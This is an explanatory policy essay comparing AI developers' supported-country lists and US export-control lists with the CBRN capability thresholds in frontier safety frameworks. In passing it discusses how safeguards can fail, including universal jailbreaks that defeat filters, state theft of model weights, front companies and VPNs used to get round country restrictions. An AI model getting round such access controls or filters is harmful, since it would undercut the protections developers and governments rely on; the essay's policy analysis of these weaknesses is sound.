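# Country restrictions on access to frontier AI, and whether they decide which states' weapons programs count

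## Why a list of countries might stand in for a list of weapons programs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most people reach them through a service that the developer runs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Each of these companies publishes a supported-country list of the countries and territories where it permits use of its service. An excluded country is one that is not on the list. Governments also restrict access. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, and at times it has limited which foreigners may obtain the models themselves.

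The same developers worry that their models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that ties its safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected to need a new tier of safeguards for any model that could substantially help the CBRN work of "moderately resourced state programs", but it did not specify which states' programs it meant. Anthropic's terms of service exclude China and Russia from all its models, weak or strong. A reader of both documents may use the country list to fill in the missing names, and conclude that "state programs" in practice means the programs of states whose people cannot open an account.

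That could be right, but one company having written both documents is weak evidence for it, and the framework's wording has since changed. Anthropic (2026) dates the state threshold to 31 March 2025 and a comprehensive rewrite of the policy to 24 February 2026. The nearest equivalent in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to a "well-resourced team", which a footnote describes as a program with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. Anthropic did not link that description to any country either.

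### What a threshold measures

Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone to do harm, compared with what they could do without it. It depends on who is asking: a clear explanation of a textbook synthesis may help a novice a good deal but give no uplift to a team of professional chemists who already know the material. Measuring uplift therefore requires deciding whose ability to assess and what baseline to compare it with. Anthropic now uses a baseline of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

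A state weapons program, meaning a government's organised effort to develop or keep CBRN weapons, already has laboratories, money and trained staff, so AI must offer it more help to make a difference. Anthropic accordingly listed novel weapons design, much faster development and a dramatic fall in technical barriers as the kinds of help that would matter to such a program. The company set a lower bar for individuals and groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree: significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it.

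Each of these bars is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, in rough outline, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. Either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques was enough to qualify. If the model qualified, the company ran a comprehensive assessment. If it then could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it treated the model as having reached that threshold, upgraded the safeguards and tested again to make sure the model had not reached the next one.

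This procedure produces a set of protections around a model, most of which apply to every user. A filter that blocks a question about nerve agents blocks it in Ohio as well as in Shenzhen. This offers a mundane explanation for why the frameworks don't name states. Measuring uplift requires an imagined actor, but it may not require knowing which government that actor works for.

The effect of a supported-country list depends on how a state gets access to the model. A user of the developer's service sends requests to the developer's computers and receives answers, so the developer can refuse the account, filter the exchange, keep records and cut the user off. But anyone who has the model weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model without the developer, whose filters and account rules no longer apply. Because a supported-country list covers only the service, it can limit access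 to a closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the weights unpublished, but it has no effect on a copy that a foreign intelligence agency has stolen.

Anthropic's framework has long treated these two routes separately. The 2025 version had "deployment" standards for use and "security" standards for the weights. The security standard then paired with the novice threshold was meant to stop non-state thieves. Protection against state-level adversaries required a higher standard, whose details Anthropic had not yet published. Anthropic could therefore bar a country with a capable intelligence service from using its models without promising to prevent that country from stealing the weights.

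### Two senses in which a state can count

A state can "count" because a threshold measures how much a model would help its weapons program, or because a developer or government denies its people access to the model, whatever the model can do. The claim that access lists decide which states count is true by definition in the second sense. It is interesting only if the lists also determine whose weapons programs developers and officials treat as dangerous.

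A list of excluded countries can easily differ from a list of weapons programs, because it names only places. Excluding a country cuts off its schoolteachers as well as its weapons laboratory, and it blocks models that can barely write a poem as well as ones that could design a pathogen. France has nuclear weapons, yet Anthropic serves customers there. Neither version of the policy exempts an ally's weapons program from the measurement.

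### The official US lists

The US government keeps several lists of countries it distrusts, for different purposes, and these are the obvious comparison for the developers' lists. A comprehensive embargo bans nearly all dealings with a country. A foreign adversary is a government, or a person outside government, that the Commerce Department has named as acting against US national security. Officials drew up the list of foreign adversaries for rules on information and communications technology. *Determination of foreign adversaries* (15 CFR 791.4, eCFR) requires "a long-term pattern or serious instances" of significantly adverse conduct, but not a weapons program.

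The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls civilian and dual-use exports, sets the Country Groups. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo. Groups D:2, D:3 and D:4 list countries that raise nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns, respectively. The memberships below follow the text in force in August 2026, chiefly the bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, except for Syria's entry, which reflects a later change.

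| List | Members |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive embargoes | Cuba, Iran. North Korea usually appears beside them, because separate rules cut off nearly all trade with it |
| Foreign adversaries (15 CFR 791.4) | China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro ("Maduro Regime") |
| Country Group D:5, arms embargo (22) | Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Central African Republic, China, Democratic Republic of Congo, Cuba, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria (see below), Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
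| Country Group D:2, nuclear (10) | Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Venezuela |
| Country Group D:3, chemical and biological (36) | Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Egypt, Georgia, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Kyrgyzstan, Lebanon, Libya, Macau, Moldova, Mongolia, North Korea, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Taiwan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
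| Country Group D:4, missile (21) | Bahrain, Belarus, China, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Macau, North Korea, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Venezuela, Yemen |

Syria is the hardest entry to classify. President Trump ended the comprehensive sanctions on 30 June 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) relaxed the export controls that September. OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), a guidance note from the Treasury's sanctions office, records that the State Department withdrew Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism on 24 August 2026. On 1 October, the State Department also removed Syria from its own list of countries to which it refuses arms exports as a matter of policy. Steptoe's *Important ITAR Update For Syria* (2026), a law firm's note, reported in mid-October that the Commerce Department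 had issued no matching rule, so Syria was still in Country Group E:1, for supporters of terrorism. Syria's status in Group D:5 is less clear. Its name is still printed there, but a note to the table gives the State Department's list precedence wherever the two differ, which suggests that Syria has in substance left the group.

Venezuela's status has changed less. The foreign-adversary entry names Maduro and his regime rather than the country, and the list was last amended in December 2024. The Commerce table puts Venezuela in all five D groups, and Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from arms export ban* counted it among the seven countries still under the arms-export policy of denial on 1 October 2026. By contrast, the State Department lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 the following February.

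The arms-embargo group and the weapons groups overlap only partly. Nine of the 22 countries in D:5, including Haiti and Somalia, appear in none of the three weapons groups. Israel and Pakistan appear in all three but are not under a US arms embargo. China has a large nuclear arsenal but is absent from D:2, so even the official nuclear list is a guide for exporters rather than a register of nuclear weapons programs.

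### Controls that turn on purpose

US law also has end-use controls, which come closer to what the safety frameworks describe. These controls require a licence because of what an item will be used for, so an exporter has to ask about purpose as well as destination. In part 744 of its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security prohibits exports to defined nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities without its permission. The prohibition can apply even if the exporter is not certain of the end use, because the regulations define "knowledge" to include "reason to know".

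A supported-country list cannot distinguish civilian uses from weapons work. It excludes a hospital in an unsupported country and admits a weapons laboratory in a supported one, unless another safeguard catches the laboratory. An end-use control can in principle admit the hospital and exclude the laboratory, but it is much harder to apply because someone has to find out what the customer is using the AI for.

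The Bureau of Industry and Security recently combined the two approaches in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule released in November to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on US chips housed elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. That amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

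The purpose matters here, but the control still applies only if the customer's home country is on a list the State Department maintains for arms sales. A Haitian company would face the same rule as a Chinese one. An Israeli or Pakistani company would not, although the Commerce Department marks Israel and Pakistan for every kind of weapon of mass destruction it tracks.

### Four tests of the claim

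If access lists really do the work of a list of adversary weapons programs, four things should hold.

The frameworks name no states, so a reader might try to infer which governments a developer had in mind from its country list. The omission allows that inference but does little to support it, since safeguards that apply to everyone would explain the omission just as well.

**The lists match known weapons programs.** If so, states with programs should be excluded, and excluded countries should mostly have programs. The official US lists help to distinguish this explanation from its main rival, that developers simply follow US embargoes and diplomacy. Israel and Pakistan are in the weapons groups but not under the arms embargo, while Haiti and Somalia are under the embargo but not in the weapons groups. A developer that serves Israel and Pakistan but refuses Haiti and Somalia is probably not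 working from a list of weapons programs.

**The lists change when models become more dangerous.** If a country list responds to the danger of weapons, it should grow or tighten around the time a model nears a capability threshold. A list that stayed the same while models went from basic chatbots to systems that need special protections would look more like a standing legal or commercial policy. Syria offers a way to test the legal explanation, because its legal position changed greatly in 2025 and 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI. If a developer admitted Syrian users soon afterwards, sanctions law would more likely explain why it had kept them out.

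**The stated reasons concern weapons.** Developers and officials sometimes explain their restrictions, and they might cite weapons programs, sanctions, local law, commercial rivalry or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. These explanations are not fully reliable, because a company has a motive to present a commercial restriction as a security measure. Its lawyers may also prefer that it give no reason. If the stated reason doesn't fit the pattern of which countries are excluded, the pattern is better evidence of the actual reason.

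## What safety frameworks and usage policies say about states

In their safety frameworks, AI developers sort dangerous users by what they know and how much they can spend. None of the chemical and biological thresholds in the table below names a country, and only one, which Anthropic has since replaced, mentions states. The OpenAI row comes from the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, and the Google DeepMind row comes from the September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic has three rows because its wording has changed, and they come from versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026) and 3.4 (2026) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

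| Framework | Actor in the lower threshold | Actor in the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | An expert, or the model working without a person |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | No second threshold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams |
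| Anthropic, February 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | "A well-resourced team" that lacks a world-leading specialist |

### Novices and experts

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, quotes the full definition, which measures that help against what someone could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk. At Critical, the level above, it also requires safeguards during development. In biology, a model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do the work itself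 without human help. The expert could work for a government, a company or neither.

OpenAI's public concern has been mostly about novices rather than state weapons programs. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected some successors of o3, a reasoning model, to reach the High threshold, and that the company feared "novice uplift", in which a model helps people with limited scientific knowledge make dangerous weapons.

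Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now has a nuclear threshold that could be matched against a list of nuclear proliferators. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as one category, but the 2025 threshold covers only biological and chemical ones. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered all four kinds of weapon. Its 2026 policy has separate thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and it mentions weapons development in general as one field that automated research could speed up. OpenAI still addresses nuclear risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, which was written for regulatory obligations and covers all four kinds of risk.

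OpenAI may soon change its wording too. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. The framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's description of that threshold does not specify an actor. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", so the user's skill matters much less.

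Google DeepMind's threshold covers assistance that would lead to severe harm by actors with low to medium resources. A small state's weapons program might count as "medium", but Google doesn't say so.

### How "state programs" left Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first reference to state programs lasted less than eleven months. In the February 2026 rewrite, the company replaced "state programs" with "threat actors" and gave expert-backed teams as an example. It also added a requirement that the weapons have the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May 2026, saying the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

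That revision produced the wording now in force. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. A well-resourced team could use such a model to get from designing an agent to deploying it without having to recruit a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic estimates there are something like hundreds. The revision made the test easier to meet because damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is now enough, but harder because the model must replace an expert, whereas in February it only had to give significant help.

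Anthropic's current thresholds are CB-1, which covers known weapons and people with basic training, and CB-2, which covers new weapons and well-resourced teams.

CB-2 fits some states badly. A government that already employs several of the world's best weapons scientists has little need for a model that can substitute for them, even if the model speeds up their work. The wording better describes a program with money and competent staff but no world-class scientist, which could belong to a smaller government or a rich armed group. The footnote gives an example of this kind, a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programs, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it would belong to a state.

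Anthropic has also changed its plans for models that cross the threshold. In 2025, it expected a model that reached the state threshold to need a new tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), for both use and security. It paired the tier below, ASL-3, with the novice threshold. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on early detection. In the policy, it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

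### Uplift found, threshold not crossed

In June 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether a model that came close to the CB-2 threshold had crossed it. The company released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of vetted partners and had the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, treats the model as having reached CB-1. It also concludes that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but does not cross CB-2, two findings that look contradictory.

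The findings are compatible because CB-2 tests whether a model can substitute for experts. If a team already has the specialist it needs and a model halves the time its project takes, the model has given the team a great deal of uplift without replacing anyone. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably accelerate expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances, but that it could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

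The best evidence that it could came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with someone skilled in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant pathology specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

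Other tests also suggested that Mythos 5 was highly capable. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given 57 people from the top of the US job market a task in predicting and designing RNA sequences. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of those people on prediction, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. Anthropic considers this kind of skill necessary for designing new biological agents but far from sufficient.

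The trials closest to weapons work had more mixed results. In one, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophic biological scenario. The non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but scrutiny found critical gaps in every plan. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. Reviewers found that the model made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones.

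Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. The model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment, going ahead with plans in which it had detected flaws and missing how errors add up over a long program. Anthropic added that results on well-defined tests tend to overstate a model's usefulness in real work, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes considerable expertise.

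This was a judgment call, and Anthropic described it as much less clear than for earlier models. The evidence is limited in both directions. There were only six pairs, all of them had the model, and the figure of 72.5 days is an estimate rather than a result from a control group. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

The wording of the threshold may have mattered as much as the evidence. The May revision took effect two weeks before the release. The February wording would have required Anthropic to decide whether the model could "significantly help" teams with expert backing, and in June it found something close to that. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the February threshold, which also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It seems more likely to have crossed the 2025 threshold, which gave substantial acceleration of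 existing processes as an example of the uplift that would count. But Anthropic had a respectable reason to change the wording. Any good research tool accelerates expert work to some extent, so a model could cross a threshold based on acceleration long before it removed the main obstacle to a weapon.

Anthropic tightened the safeguards anyway. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers, automatic filters that detect certain topics, to restrict frontier biology research. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers one goes to a weaker model. In September, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also counted as CB-1 but not CB-2. It kept the same biological safeguards.

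### States as thieves

Anthropic is much more willing to write about states when the subject is the theft of model weights. A security standard ranks the attackers who might steal the weights, so it has to cover intelligence services whether or not they are interested in weapons of mass destruction.

The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programs that used broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new kind of attack or by recruiting an insider, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected a model at this level not to meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, which further testing was supposed to confirm.

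In a small amendment in May 2025, Anthropic followed the same reasoning and excluded insiders working for a state, and other sophisticated insiders, from the standard. The novice threat depends on many people getting an unfiltered model, and the company thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the filters, than from a theft.

The argument that models offer little to a capable state looks weaker if Mythos 5 can significantly help a well-resourced team. Anthropic nevertheless kept its ASL-3 security controls for the release. It acknowledged that a sophisticated state that tried hard "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. But it did not believe that such states were currently prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the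 market.

The current policy recommends a higher standard to the industry for CB-2. Anthropic suggests security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. SL4 is meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers. But Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces the recommendations.

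Similarly, under the threshold for automated research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even users "backed by top-tier states" would not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But Anthropic also says that actors inside a credible safety regime need not be treated as threats to one another's weights. This is the closest the policy comes to separating dangerous states from safe ones, and it draws the line differently from any embargo. Read literally, it would count an American ally that refused to join such a regime as a threat, but not a rival that joined and complied. Anthropic doesn't say which side of the line any country is on.

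### Usage policies and their exceptions

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A supported-country list determines whether someone may open an account, and the usage policy applies from then on. A chemist in a French government laboratory and a hobbyist in Lyon can both sign up for Claude, but neither may use it to develop a nerve agent. Including a nuclear-armed country on the list therefore does not mean that the company approves of its arsenal.

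A developer can rarely verify who employs a user, so it enforces the ban largely by filtering requests based on their content. Those filters also block legitimate work, since a vaccine researcher and a weapons scientist may ask similar questions about the same pathogen.

Developers therefore exempt some users from the filters, though these users still may not work on weapons. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to set criteria for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and to show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and record-keeping, gave equivalent assurance. In earlier plans for this system, Anthropic had said it would consider applicants' overall trustworthiness and whether the proposed use was beneficial. The program for biological work with Mythos 5 is likewise for vetted users with specific beneficial purposes. Nationality is not among these criteria,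 although a reviewer could consider it when judging "trustworthiness".

Since 2024, Anthropic has had a written policy that lets it adjust its usage rules by contract for selected government agencies. It decides case by case whether the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate, given the agency's mission and legal authority. Its published example allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons design and use, disinformation, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Being in a supported country is not enough to qualify an agency for an exception, because Anthropic must also select it.

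In a dispute in early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Neither use has anything to do with CBRN weapons, and the customer was the government of Anthropic's own country. Because Anthropic objected only to these two uses, it had evidently accepted a good deal of other military work, so its general rule against weapons was looser for the US military than for an ordinary customer. That difference came from a negotiated contract, not from the capability thresholds or the supported-country list.

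### Should the thresholds name states?

Leaving states out has a good practical justification. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with PhD scientists and experienced users of language models, and telling them which government to imagine working for would not have made the results more informative. Anthropic describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, in which a model that exceeds certain capabilities triggers stricter safeguards. There is no obvious reason to name a country in either the capability thresholds or the safeguards.

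A list of adversary states could also make the tests worse. The 2025 policy told testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal it, and the official list of permitted customers gives little protection in either case. A weapons program can buy access through a front company or send a student to a university in a supported country, and it can begin in a state that nobody was watching. Governments also change faster than good tests do, as Syria's changing status on the US lists shows. A developer that measured danger only against today's adversaries might miss future ones, as well as groups with no state behind them.

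Developers arguably cannot avoid judging particular actors altogether. In 2025, Anthropic promised to map the most likely threats as "combinations of actors (if relevant)", routes of attack and types of harm. In 2026, it judged that sophisticated states were not currently prioritizing the theft of Mythos 5's biological abilities. It is hard to see how anyone could reach that view without considering particular intelligence services. Anthropic presumably did so without publishing their names. The public may therefore look for such judgments in the supported-country lists, which developers may have drawn up for legal or commercial reasons.

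The reply is right about security and vetting, because someone has to decide which attackers are plausible and which applicants to trust. It is much weaker against the thresholds, which don't involve such decisions. A supported-country list also doesn't supply what the security judgment lacks, because the list has no bearing on theft.

How much nationality matters for access through the service depends on how well the filters work. If they reliably stop weapons work, whether a state's scientists can open accounts makes little difference to CBRN risk. If a skilled team can get past them, an excluded country's program still has to get around the country restriction, while a supported country's program does not, even when the model would give both the same uplift.

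## The supported-country lists of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic list only the places they serve, so readers have to work out which countries they exclude. On the page for its API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models, OpenAI says it publishes no separate list of unsupported countries.

A company that lists only the countries it supports doesn't have to explain why others are left out. The list doesn't show whether a country is missing because US law forbids the business, because the company fears what the country's government might do with the model, or because the company hasn't yet done the work of opening there.

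### How the companies check

Anyone who tries to sign up for OpenAI's services or create an API key from an unlisted place gets an error message. In its help page *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns that it may suspend existing accounts that connect from unlisted places, and that travellers may have trouble logging in. It also blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unlisted country.

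Anthropic's checks are similar. Users must be physically in a supported location and log in with a phone number from one, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. When a card fails, Anthropic tells the customer to check the billing address against a list of supported billing locations.

Companies that build products on these models may have to enforce the lists themselves. *Authorize access to language model providers based on country* (Bowers, about August 2024) copied all three developers' lists into the code of Zed, a text editor for programmers. Zed's server checks the country that Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic, infers from the user's IP address. If the country isn't on the developer's list, the server returns error 451, the web's standard code for "unavailable for legal reasons". Zed chose the legal wording, so it isn't evidence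 of the developers' reasons. The server also refuses anyone who connects through Tor, a network that hides users' locations.

None of these checks concerns nationality. A Russian chemist who lives in Berlin and has a German phone and bank card passes all of them, but a French aid worker in Minsk fails. For Colab, Google's service for running code on Google's computers, the restriction depends on the machine's location rather than the user's, according to the copy of Google's documentation in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/available-regions.txt* (2026).

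### Subtracting the lists from the United Nations

In June 2026, OpenAI's API list had 188 entries. Three of them (the Holy See, Palestine and Taiwan) are not UN members, so the list covered 185 of the UN's 193 members and left out eight: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, the list for the chatbot, is longer because it includes territories such as Greenland and Bermuda, but it omitted the same eight countries that month.

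The same subtraction leaves nine countries for Google's Gemini API and 21 for the Claude app, whose list is in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*.

| Service and date of list | UN members missing | Hong Kong and Macau | Occupied parts of Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API and ChatGPT, June 2026 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela (8) | Both missing | "Ukraine (with certain exceptions)", which OpenAI does not name |
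| Google Gemini API, June 2026 | Afghanistan, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Syria (9) | Both missing, although Google opened the Gemini web app to Hong Kong in March 2026 | Ukraine listed without exceptions |
| Anthropic Claude app, April 2026 | Afghanistan, Belarus, Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Iran, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Yemen (21) | Both missing | Ukraine listed without exceptions, although Anthropic's API list of about August 2024 left out Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk |

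All three companies exclude Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Their lists differ on fourteen other countries. Google serves Venezuela, which the other two exclude. OpenAI serves Afghanistan and Myanmar, which the other two exclude. Only Anthropic excludes the other eleven, nine of which are in Africa.

All three companies are American and subject to the same sanctions laws, so if one lawfully serves a country, US law cannot require the others to exclude it. The law could still indirectly explain some of the differences between their lists, because one company's lawyers may be more cautious than another's about the same rule.

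The subtraction misses Kosovo, which isn't a UN member. Google serves it but OpenAI and Anthropic don't, although the United States recognises Kosovo and has no obvious dispute with it. Google lists Antarctica but not French Polynesia. Anthropic lists both "Bosnia and Herzegovina" and "Herzegovina". The people who maintain these lists evidently don't consider every entry carefully, so a country's absence doesn't necessarily reflect a policy.

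### Countries that were once missing

Many countries that these companies now serve were missing from their lists a few years ago. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* reproduced the list of 95 countries where the Claude app was available in 2023. It omitted Canada, every member of the European Union, Brazil, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the team was working to open in Canada as soon as possible, but gave no definite reason for the delay. Anthropic opened the app across Europe in May 2024, according to Mezha's *Anthropic launches Claude AI bot across Europe including Ukraine* (2024). The 2023 omissions were a poor guide to which countries were adversaries, since they included France.

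OpenAI's list has grown too. In January 2023, the user abooodksa2005 complained on OpenAI's developer forum that Saudi Arabia was unsupported, in a thread titled *Why is OpenAI API not supported in certain countries?* Other users started threads about access from Vietnam and Venezuela. Mapify, a software service, displays an older, undated copy of OpenAI's list without Afghanistan, Bahrain, Cambodia, Egypt or Ethiopia. VPNCentral's *FIX*, an undated guide to getting around the restrictions, listed both Afghanistan and Ukraine as countries without service. VPNCentral is a weak source because it promotes VPNs, tools that disguise a user's location, but Mapify's copy also omits Afghanistan. By about August 2024, Zed's copy of OpenAI's list included Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine, but still not Venezuela.

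Google was slow to open its API in Europe. dimale17, in *Generative AI SDK from Greece*, found that a Google sample project worked in India but failed in Greece until Google opened the service to the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Zed's later copy of Google's country list still lacked ten European countries that Google has since added, among them Albania, Monaco, San Marino, Serbia and Ukraine. Local regulation is a more plausible explanation for these delays than suspicion of the countries themselves.

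Every change between these copies is an addition. The eight countries missing from OpenAI's list and the 21 missing from Anthropic's are the same ones that were missing from Zed's copies in about August 2024. Since then, the companies' models have come much closer to the biological thresholds in their frameworks, but neither company has removed a country from its list. This is evidence against the idea that the companies base their lists on how dangerous their models are, although copies this far apart might not show a country that a company briefly added or removed.

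### The cut-off of July 2024

In the best-known tightening of country restrictions, OpenAI emailed developers in late June 2024 whose API traffic came from unsupported regions and warned that it would block such traffic from 9 July. It did not change its list of supported countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one developer who wanted to comply but had several API keys and couldn't tell which was producing the traffic. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support team told the developer that the traffic came from China or Hong Kong and made up about 5 percent of the total.

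Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* reports that OpenAI blocked mainland China and Hong Kong when it released ChatGPT, but enforced the restriction unevenly. Users in China who could not open the chatbot in a browser could often still send requests to the API without a VPN. Those requests sometimes failed, which suggests that OpenAI knew where they came from. Developers told Lu that the July measure only made the existing restriction official.

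An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "taking additional steps to block API traffic" from regions it did not support, but the statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*, gave no reason. GZERO Media found no action by either government that had forced OpenAI to act, and guessed in *OpenAI blocks access in China* that the move was precautionary.

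Lu suggests that OpenAI may have expected new US rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. In May, Reuters reported that the department was planning export controls on closed-weight models, and members of Congress introduced the ENFORCE Act, a bill that would have given the department clearer power to impose them. These were all proposals or plans, and none required OpenAI to do anything.

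Lu also considers two security motives: displeasure at hacking by Chinese groups, and fear that Chinese developers were using OpenAI's outputs to improve their own models. The second would explain the measure well, because an API makes it easy to collect outputs in bulk. Yicai Global's *OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* reported a Chinese newspaper's guess that the reasons included legal compliance and data security. These are outsiders' inferences, and none involves a finding about chemical or biological weapons.

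### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud

Chinese businesses could still buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. On 25 June 2024, the day many Chinese developers learned of the cut-off, Microsoft's official account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, published instructions for moving from OpenAI to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft told PYMNTS that its service in China had not changed and that eligible customers still had access, through models that ran outside the country. It said the same about Hong Kong in the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*, and added that OpenAI, as an independent company, made its own decisions. Liu and Osawa report in *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China* that three customers of Azure's Chinese joint venture confirmed they had access.

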